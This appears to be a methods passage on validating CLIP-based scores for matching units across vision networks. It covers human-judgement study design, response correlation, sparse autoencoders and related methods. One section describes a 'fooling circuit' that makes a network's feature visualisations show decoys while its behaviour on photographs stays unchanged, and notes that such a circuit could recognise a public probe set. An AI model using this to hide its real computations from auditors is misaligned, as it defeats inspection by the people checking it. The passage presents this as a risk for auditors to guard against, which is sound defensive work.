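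The experiments on single units support self-similarity, the denominator of the self-versus-cross ratio, but they don't test cross-similarity, the numerator. *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models* illustrates its highest scores with two units at about 0.9, one for close-ups of koalas and one for hockey. People would find each unit's images coherent, but they wouldn't say the two units respond to the same thing.

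The hardest cases across networks are pairs of coherent units with related subjects, and Levels has the closest evidence on these. SigLIP matched human judgements on 82 percent of triplets when one image came from a different category, but on only 53 percent when all three came from the same category. A score based on such an encoder should therefore probably rate two dog units as more similar than a dog unit and a car unit. It is much less certain that the score would show whether two dog units respond to the same breed, body part or pose.

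### Designing a direct test

A direct test would show people pairs of units and compare their judgements with the scores. Suppose researchers have scored 10,000 pairs of units from two networks. A random sample would contain few pairs with very high or very low scores, so it is better to divide the range into five intervals and draw 60 pairs from each. A correlation from such a sample will be higher than one from all 10,000 pairs, because extreme pairs are easier to rank. To estimate the agreement for the full set, the researchers have to weight each interval by its share of the 10,000 pairs.

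The sample should also include cases that are likely to cause errors:

- units with different subjects but similar backgrounds, such as dogs and lawns
- units whose images share a brand name or other written words
- matching units with varied images, such as two that respond to stripes
- two separate sets of images from the same unit, which people should recognise as a match

The last group identifies inattentive raters. In Levels, 16 easy triplets on which everyone had agreed in advance served the same purpose.

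#### The question

In each trial, a person sees two pairs of units, with one grid of images per unit, and chooses the pair whose grids show more similar things. The grids should contain the images used to compute the score, so that any disagreement between the person and the score comes from the encoder or the formula. The pairs should be placed on the screen in random order.

Four grids of 20 images make 80, which is a lot to take in. Some trials can use the same unit from the first network in both pairs, so the person compares one grid with two candidates. This cuts the total to 60 and keeps the variety of the first unit's images the same in both pairs.

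The instructions should tell raters that "the same thing" can be an object, a colour, a texture or a type of scene. Raters told to ignore superficial features, as in the test with 49 raters, would count a correct match between two units that respond to red as a failure.

A choice between two pairs tests only the order of the scores, because people have to pick one even if both pairs are poor matches. After each choice, they should therefore also say whether the two grids in each pair show the same thing. The score at which half of the answers are yes gives a threshold for counting a pair as a match.

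#### Agreement among raters

The score can't be expected to predict choices on which people themselves are divided. To measure this limit, six people should answer each trial. One holds out each person in turn and takes the majority of the other five, which can't be a tie. The ceiling $c$ is how often the held-out person agrees with that majority, and the score's agreement $a$ is how often the score favours the same pair as that majority. The share of the possible improvement over guessing is then

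$$\frac{a - 0.5}{c - 0.5}$$

If the score agrees in 74 percent of cases and people agree in 80 percent, the ratio of their agreement above chance (50 percent) is 0.24/0.30, or 0.80. The ratio can exceed 1, because the score may predict the majority better than one person does. It helps to compute the ratio separately for small and large differences in score. An agreement of 55 percent is poor if people agree in 80 percent of the same trials, but close to the limit if they agree in only 58 percent.

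Response times also measure difficulty and are easy to collect. In Levels, people took longer on triplets where they disagreed more, with correlations between 0.33 and 0.44 depending on the type of triplet.

#### Raw score against ratio

Raw cross-similarity and the baseline-subtracted ratio will rank the same pair higher in most random trials, so only trials where they rank the pairs differently can show which measure is better. One such trial compares the matched pair of stripe units, which has a cross-similarity of 0.55, with the strawberry and raspberry units, which have 0.70. The fruit pair has the higher raw score but the lower ratio, so people's choice between the pairs will match only one of the measures.

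If the two measures were equally good, people would side with the ratio in half of these trials. Suppose they really side with it in a share $p$. To detect this with 80 percent probability, using a two-sided test at the 5 percent level, the number of trials has to be about

$$n = \left( \frac{1.96 \sqrt{0.25} + 0.84 \sqrt{p(1-p)}}{p - 0.5} \right)^2$$

| Share of conflicting trials in which people side with the ratio | Trials needed |
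|---|---|
| 55% | 782 |
| 60% | 194 |
| 70% | 47 |

Errors in the majority's answers bring the observed share closer to 50 percent. If the ratio is actually right in 65 percent of the trials but the majority picks the wrong pair 15 percent of the time, the observed share is 0.65 × 0.85 + 0.35 × 0.15, or about 60 percent. For a share of that size, 194 conflicting trials is a sensible number to plan for. If the two measures conflict in one random trial out of five, finding 194 by chance would take 970 trials, so selecting them in advance requires far fewer. The estimate of overall agreement should exclude these selected trials because they are harder than typical ones.

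#### The total number of trials

To estimate an overall agreement of about 75 percent to within 5 percentage points, the study needs

$$n = \frac{1.96^2 \times 0.75 \times 0.25}{0.05^2} \approx 290$$

independent trials. Trials that reuse the same units are not fully independent. Each trial shows two pairs of units, so if each pair appears in four trials, a trial has a pair in common with six others. If the outcomes of trials with a common pair have a correlation of 0.1, the number has to grow by a factor of roughly 1 + 6 × 0.1 = 1.6. That makes about 465 ordinary trials and 310 conflicting ones. With six people per trial, the study needs about 4,650 answers, compared with 3,000 in the user study of the MonoSemanticity score. At 30 seconds per answer, this is about 39 hours of work, spread over perhaps 60 people.

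The analysis should resample units and raters rather than single answers, because one unusual unit or careless rater affects many answers. It should also report agreement for individual pairs of units separately from agreement for averages over layers or networks, because averages can hide errors about single pairs. With LPIPS, averages hid errors about single units.

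## Checking a score against the units' behaviour

Two units can compute different functions even when people agree that their top-activating images show the same thing. Those images show only what activates each unit most, and most of a unit's effect on its network comes from other images. Oikarinen and Weng (2024), in *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons*, measured this in a ResNet-50. They set each channel to zero in turn and recorded how much the network's accuracy and loss changed on each of ImageNet's 50,000 validation images. They then computed the share of the total absolute change that came from the images with the highest activations.

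| Images with the highest activations | First layer | Last block | All channels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 (0.03%) | 0.05% | 0.32% | 0.26% |
| 100 (0.2%) | 0.32% | 2.01% | 1.52% |
| 1,000 (2%) | 2.74% | 13.59% | 10.22% |
| 5,000 (10%) | 12.42% | 39.38% | 31.42% |
| 25,000 (50%) | 55.23% | 84.55% | 77.46% |

An image in the top 15 matters about nine times as much as an average image, but 15 images are too few to account for much of the total. The total also includes many changes too small to alter a prediction, so the table may understate the importance of the top images.

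### When the CLIP score and the response correlation disagree

Response correlation on images kept out of the pairing can check a finished CLIP score. Each measure can be high or low, which gives four combinations:

| | High response correlation | Low response correlation |
|---|---|---|
| **High CLIP score** | Both units respond to dogs' faces | One responds to terriers, the other to hounds |
| **Low CLIP score** | Both respond to vertical stripes, but zebras rank highest for one and window blinds for the other | One responds to dogs, the other to brick walls |

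Suppose 1,000 images include 20 terriers and 20 hounds. One unit has an activation of 1 on terriers and 0 on everything else, and the other does the same for hounds. An encoder that places all dogs close together gives the pair a high score, but the correlation between the units' activations is −0.02. If each unit also had an activation of 0.3 on the other kind of dog, the correlation would be 0.54.

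Suppose the 1,000 images include 50 zebras and 50 window blinds. One stripe unit has an activation of 1 on zebras and 0.9 on blinds, the other has the reverse, and both are inactive on the rest. With *k* = 20, the first unit's top images are all zebras and the second's are all blinds, so the CLIP score is low even though the response correlation is 0.99.

A simple way to investigate such a disagreement is to take unit A's top images and look at unit B's activations on them:

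$$T_{A \to B} = \frac{m_B(\text{A's top images}) - m_B(\text{all images})}{m_B(\text{B's top images}) - m_B(\text{all images})}$$

Here $m_B$ is B's mean activation on a set of images. The result is 0.89 for the stripe units. For the dog units, it is −0.02 if they ignore each other's breed and 0.28 if they respond weakly to it. The calculation needs no encoder, and computing it in both directions shows whether one unit responds to a broader category than the other.

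Pairs selected for their high response correlation will rarely fall in the right-hand column, so researchers also need to sample pairs by CLIP score alone to find out how often a high score is misleading.

### Moderate activations

A unit can respond to different things at different strengths. Oikarinen and Weng found a ResNet-50 channel that responds strongly to snow and skiing and more weakly to dog-like animals. A skiing unit in another network could match that channel's top images perfectly but not respond to dogs.

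Many units may respond to different things at lower activations than at their highest. *CLIP-Dissect* (2022) shows random samples from the top 0.1, 1 and 5 percent of images for the most interpretable units in two networks. The units' descriptions fitted the top 0.1 percent well, but images from the wider ranges often showed different things. Some of this is unavoidable, because a probe set may contain few images of what a unit responds to most. However, *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations* (2023) reports preliminary experiments in which networks used several activation ranges in their decisions, so the lower ranges are not just noise.

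To test a pair of units, A and B, one can divide each unit's positive activations into ranges, sample 20 images per unit from each range and compute the self-versus-cross ratio for that range. A pair might score 0.9 in the top 0.1 percent and 0.2 between the top 1 and 5 percent. Images in the lower ranges are usually more varied, so many units will fail the coherence test there. For those units, one can check where B ranks A's images. If images between the 90th and 95th percentiles for A have a median percentile of 91 for B, the units respond similarly in this range, while a median of 50 would suggest that they don't.

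Oikarinen and Weng instead describe a unit over its whole range as a weighted sum of concepts:

$$s(x) = \sum_i w_i \, P(c_i \mid x)$$

$P(c_i \mid x)$ is the estimated probability that concept $c_i$ appears in image $x$, and the weights $w_i$ are fitted to the unit's activations. For the skiing channel, snowmobiles have a weight of 2.78 and skis 2.60. Comparing two units' weights could reveal a secondary response to dogs that isn't visible in their top images, as long as the list of concepts includes dogs.

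### Inhibition

Two units can respond to the same thing but differ in what suppresses them. Suppose two dog units both activate at 8 on a dog alone. When the dog sits in a car, one unit stays at 8 and the other falls to 2. Both will have dogs without cars as their top images, and if the probe set contains few dogs in cars, their response correlation will be high too.

Karantzas and colleagues measured how much suppression matters in area V4 of macaque visual cortex. They predicted each neuron's modelled response to an image from the image's similarity to the pictures that activated the neuron most and least. For neurons with graded responses, these predictions explained 23 percent of the variance on average, compared with 4 percent when random pictures replaced both sets. Replacing only the least-activating pictures also lowered the explained variance significantly for these neurons, but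 this replacement made little difference for neurons that respond strongly to only a few images.

In artificial networks, the activation function often hides suppression by turning every negative value into zero. Recording the weighted sum before this step makes it possible to rank the images that produce the lowest values. But a low value can simply mean that nothing in the image excited the unit. *Letting the neural code speak* equalises the contrast of all images before ranking them, so that faint images don't fill the lowest ranks. Even then, the least-activating images may have nothing in common, as Karantzas and colleagues found for a simulated complex cell, a type of neuron.

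A more direct test is to edit a picture that activates both units by adding an object from the least-activating images, then compare how far each activation falls. Repeating the edit with an unrelated object of the same size in the same place controls for the effect of covering part of the picture.

### Features that occur together

If every boat in the probe set is on water and most pictures of water contain boats, a boat unit and a water unit can have nearly the same top images. Their activations will also rise and fall together, so this pair can pass both the CLIP comparison and the correlation test.

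A second probe set can distinguish a unit that responds to boats from one that responds to water if it includes boats on trailers and lakes without boats. In *Sparse Autoencoders for Scientifically Rigorous Interpretation of Vision Models*, Stevens, Chao and colleagues (2025) report a case where a second set changed the interpretation. They found an SAE latent in CLIP that responds to Rio de Janeiro, the Brazilian flag and the pavement pattern of Copacabana Beach, but not to Machu Picchu or the Argentine flag. They then searched DINOv2 for a counterpart and found a latent that was active on their Brazilian pictures, but its top images from ImageNet were of lamps.

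The other test is to edit the images. If covering the boat in a photo lowers one unit's activation from 6 to 1 and the other's only from 6 to 5.7, the two respond to different parts of the picture. Covering many patches in turn gives a map of these drops for each unit, and one can correlate the two maps. A grey patch is itself an unusual object, so it helps to repeat the test with plausible background in its place.

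Top-activating images are a poor substitute for this experiment. Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021), in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, asked people which of two image patches would change a unit's activation more if it were covered. With simple aids such as natural images from the dataset, people chose correctly in about two thirds of trials, while guessing would be correct in half. Images synthesised to activate the unit were no more helpful.

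### How later layers use the output

A unit's function also depends on what the network does with its output. *Don't trust your eyes* (Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2023) cites an example from neuroscience. Lehky and Sejnowski trained a network in which some units looked like edge detectors, judging by their inputs, but their outgoing connections showed that they detected whether a shaded surface was convex or concave.

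Testing a unit's effect on the network's output requires changing the unit's activation and observing the result. Stevens and colleagues do this for SAE latents. They encode a layer's activations, change one latent and reconstruct the activations from the edited code. They then add back the SAE's original reconstruction error, so that only the edit can change the output.

To compare a pair of units from two classifiers with the same classes, one could switch off each unit in its own network and correlate the resulting changes in class probabilities. A low correlation would mean that the networks use the units differently, or that other units in one network compensate for the loss.

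### Predicting one network's concepts from another

*Representational Similarity via Interpretable Visual Concepts*, whose method is called RSVC, goes beyond single pairs by using a whole layer of one network to predict each concept in another. For each object class, it cuts images into patches and records a layer's activations $A$, with one row per patch. It then approximates them with ten concepts:

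$$A_1 \approx U_1 W_1$$

Each row of $W_1$ is a concept, and each column of $U_1$ gives one concept's strength in every patch. A sparse linear regression predicts these strengths from the second network's activations. The similarity score for a concept is the correlation between its predicted and actual strengths.

The researchers tested this on two ResNet-18 bird classifiers with a known difference. For one network, they added a small pink square to 70 percent of the training images of a duck called the common eider. For the other, they added it to half of the images of every species, so the square carried no information about species. RSVC found a pink-square concept in the first network that the second network could barely predict, while two other concepts still had high similarity. The square covers only 20 × 20 pixels, so CLIP embeddings of whole photographs might barely reflect it.

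*Representational Similarity via Interpretable Visual Concepts* also tests whether a mismatch affects the network's decisions. Its replacement test works as follows:

1. Replace one concept's strengths in the first network with those predicted from the second.
2. Rebuild the activations and pass them to the classifier's output layer.
3. Compare the outputs with those obtained when the first network's own activations supply the prediction.

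Across four pairs of models, replacing less similar concepts changed the output more, but only if the concept was important to the classifier. A CLIP score can't be used to tell which concepts are important. If a concept has a correlation of 0.4 and replacing it leaves every prediction unchanged, the mismatch has little practical effect.

RSVC also helps explain low scores by showing the patches where its prediction of a concept's activation was most above or below the actual value. This is useful because two concepts can share their top images but be uncorrelated on the rest. For example, a ResNet-50 had a concept for hands lifting barbells. The prediction from a small vision Transformer was too high for weight plates and too low for people around gym equipment, so the Transformer seemed to lack a concept for this specific combination. The same method works for two units if their activations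 are standardised first.

RSVC does not show whether any single unit in the second network matches a concept, because the regression can combine many units. Ten concepts per class also leave part of each layer's activity unexplained, and this part varies between networks.

### Features shared by image and text encoders

Cornet, Besançon and Le Borgne (2025), in *Explaining How Visual, Textual and Multimodal Encoders Share Concepts*, compared 21 encoders, including some that process only text. They trained SAEs on the encoders' layers and gave images to the image encoders and the matching captions to the text encoders. They paired each latent $i$ in encoder $A$ with a latent in encoder $B$ by the highest-correlation rule, then averaged the correlations $\rho_i$:

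$$\text{wMPPC}_{A \to B} = \frac{\sum_i S_i \, \rho_i}{\sum_i S_i}$$

The weight $S_i$ is the latent's total activation over the dataset. If two latents have correlations of 0.9 and 0.1 and total activations of 9 and 1, the weighted average is 0.82 instead of the unweighted 0.5.

The table gives the averages for ten large encoders on 118,287 photographs from MSCOCO:

| Layers searched | Image to image | Image to text | Text to image | Text to text |
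|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.463 | 0.204 | 0.168 | 0.367 |
| Last only | 0.265 | 0.213 | 0.173 | 0.249 |

Scores within each type of encoder fall when the search covers only the last layer, partly because there are far fewer candidates. Scores between image and text encoders stay about the same, and Cornet and colleagues conclude that what the two types share lies mostly in their last layers. The result also depends on the captions. With image–text pairs from the web, the last-layer score from images to text was only 0.119.

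The researchers also looked for latents in CLIP that a group of encoders $G$ shares and another group $H$ lacks:

$$\Delta_i = S_i \left( \big(\min_{g \in G} \rho_{i,g}\big)^2 - \big(\max_{h \in H} \rho_{i,h}\big)^2 \right)$$

For example, if a latent's lowest correlation with group $G$ is 0.6 and its highest with group $H$ is 0.3, the bracket equals 0.36 − 0.09 = 0.27. Group $G$ contained a second SAE on CLIP and two other image encoders trained with text. Group $H$ contained DINOv2 and two other encoders trained without text. Cornet and colleagues examined the 81 latents with the highest values, 1 percent of the total. These included latents for rooms of a house, old photographs and children of particular ages. One was active on horses, skis, bicycles and surfboards, all of which people ride.

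Correlation can identify a shared "riding" latent even if an image encoder embeds pictures of horses and surfboards far apart. A CLIP score for the same latents would depend on how close together the chosen encoder places these images. Correlation also works for text encoders, which have no top-activating images of their own.

Frequently active latents dominate the average, and an SAE may miss some of a network's features. The descriptions of the 81 latents came from inspecting images that activated them, so they have the same limits as any interpretation based on top images.

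### A shared sparse code

Separate SAEs can divide the same features differently. To avoid this, Thasarathan, Forsyth and colleagues (2025), in *Universal Sparse Autoencoders*, trained one set of 6,144 latents for the last layers of DINOv2, SigLIP and a vision Transformer classifier. Each training step encodes an image's activations from one network, chosen at random, and uses the result to reconstruct the activations of all three:

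$$L = \sum_{j=1}^{3} \left\| A^{(j)} - Z^{(i)} D^{(j)} \right\|$$

$Z^{(i)}$ is the code computed from network $i$, and $D^{(j)}$ maps it to the activations of network $j$. Each latent, such as latent 12, has the same role in the code for every network, so latents don't need to be paired across networks.

Codes from one network explained some of the variance in the others' activations, so the networks share information. To see which latents they share, the researchers counted how often each latent was active for each network and summarised the counts as an entropy. The entropy is 1 when a latent is active equally often for all three networks, about 0.63 when it is active equally often for only two, and 0 when it is active for only one. More than 1,000 latents were at the top of this scale, and a second group was around 0.6.

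A latent can be active equally often for each network but on different images, so Thasarathan and colleagues also measured how often a latent active for one network was active for all three on the same image patch. The share was 27 percent for DINOv2, 34 percent for SigLIP and 33 percent for the classifier. For roughly the 100 most important latents, it was between 50 and 80 percent.

The reported correlation between a latent's importance and the number of times it was active in all three networks is 0.63. Some of this correlation comes from how the two are measured, because a latent that is active more often will tend to score higher on both.

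Unlike a CLIP score, this method compares activity patch by patch and can find features that only one network uses. Some latents active only for DINOv2 responded to converging perspective lines or to the tilt of a scene. A CLIP score could miss these features, because photographs that share them can show very different subjects.

The main uncertainty is whether joint training finds shared features or creates them. Thasarathan and colleagues compared the shared latents with those of SAEs trained separately on each network. Only 23 percent of the shared latents closely matched a latent in the SAE for SigLIP, 26 percent in the one for DINOv2 and 38 percent in the one for the classifier. The unmatched latents may be real features that the separate SAEs missed, or combinations that joint training produced because they helped to reconstruct the activations of all three networks.

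### Dimensions that recur across 162 models

Finding out whether a shared feature is common to vision models in general requires comparing more than two networks. Mahner, Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models*, compared 162 models on 22,248 photographs from the THINGS dataset. For each model, they computed the similarity of every pair of images in the layer before the output, then approximated these similarities with 50 dimensions, each of which assigns every image a value of zero or more.

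The study matched the dimensions of each pair of models one to one and measured the squared cosine similarity between matched dimensions across all the images. A dimension's universality is its average similarity over the other 161 models, corrected for the agreement that remains after shuffling the images. Universality ranged from almost 0 to 0.54. Two runs of the method on the same model typically reached only 0.84, and even the most universal dimensions were well below that.

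Mahner and colleagues repeated the analysis with ObjectNet, a collection of images showing objects in cluttered scenes and from unusual angles. The models ranked similarly by average universality on both image sets, with a correlation of 0.81. A comparison of units needs a second probe set like this, although a stable ranking of models doesn't guarantee stable scores for individual dimensions.

In the same study, people looked at the 64 images with the highest values for each of 1,059 dimensions. They found no clear theme in 78 percent of the least universal dimensions, compared with 4 percent of the most universal. But universality had almost no correlation with how much a dimension contributed to its model's similarity structure. If the same is true of units, a comparison that keeps only coherent units may exclude some that matter as much to their networks as the ones it keeps.

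Because every image contributes to the comparison, agreement on the top images alone can't produce a high universality score. But the dimensions summarise a whole layer and don't correspond to single units. The method also can't separate features that a model stores in overlapping form, and the photographs show only everyday objects.

### Manipulated visualisations

Synthesised images add a further risk, because someone can change them without changing how the network processes photographs. Geirhos and colleagues built a "fooling circuit" into InceptionV1 to demonstrate this. The circuit includes a small classifier that detects whether the input is a natural image or one produced by an optimiser. In simplified form, the manipulated unit's activation is

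$$A = \text{ReLU}\big(F - k(1 - E)\big) + \text{ReLU}(D - kE)$$

where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, $F$ is the original unit's activation, $D$ is the activation of a decoy unit, $k$ is a large constant, and $E$ is 1 for natural images and 0 for optimised ones. With $F = 3$, $D = 7$ and $k = 1{,}000$, the activation is 3 on a natural image and 7 on an optimised one. An optimiser searching for the image that activates $A$ most will therefore find what activates the decoy.

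Geirhos and colleagues used such circuits to make a unit's visualisation show the Mona Lisa and to swap the visualisations of all units in the last layer. The circuits' classifier was right on 99.49 percent of test images, and the network's accuracy on ImageNet fell only from 69.146 to 68.744 percent. A different method, which needs no classifier, gave all 512 units in a ResNet-50 layer nearly the same visualisation without changing the network's accuracy.

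A CLIP score based on synthesised images could therefore show a perfect match between unrelated units, or no match between identical ones. Top-activating photographs are much safer against this attack, because the manipulated unit responds to them as the original did. In principle, someone could build a similar circuit that recognises the images in a public probe set, which is a reason to use private images when auditing a network from an untrusted source.

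Ordinary networks also process synthesised images differently from natural ones. Geirhos and colleagues found that, in the first two thirds of the layers of an unmodified InceptionV1, natural images of a class and an image synthesised for that class produced activations about as different as those for two unrelated classes. They also found that 0.2 to 0.7 percent of the channels in three ResNets were never active on ImageNet's training images, yet the visualisations of such channels looked normal.

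Geirhos and colleagues' theoretical result does extend to photographs. Suppose we know only which images activate a unit most and least, and that these activations are 10 and 0. If we guess 5 for every other image, we can never be wrong by more than 5. Their proof shows that no method can guarantee a smaller maximum error, even if we know that the unit belongs to a neural network. This is a worst case, and real units are usually more predictable, but the evidence for a unit's behaviour on other images still has to come from its responses to them.

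### What to report

A report of a CLIP-based comparison should contain:

- the networks, layers and type of unit, and for SAE latents, how well they match between two SAEs trained on the same layer
- the rule for pairing units, the share of units it covers, and the number of matches with untrained networks and with shuffled inputs, as Dravid and colleagues provide
- the source and size of the probe set, how it was split, the value of *k*, any cropping, and how each image's activations were reduced to one number
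- the exact encoders, their relation to the networks, and the results for each encoder separately
- the formula, the random baseline, the number of pairs that failed the coherence test, and the distribution of scores with confidence intervals
- the response correlation of each pair on held-out images, with examples of pairs for which it disagrees with the CLIP score
- the results for moderate and low activations, and for a second probe set or edited images
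- any check against human judgements of the same pairs
- the images, embeddings and activations, or the code to reproduce them
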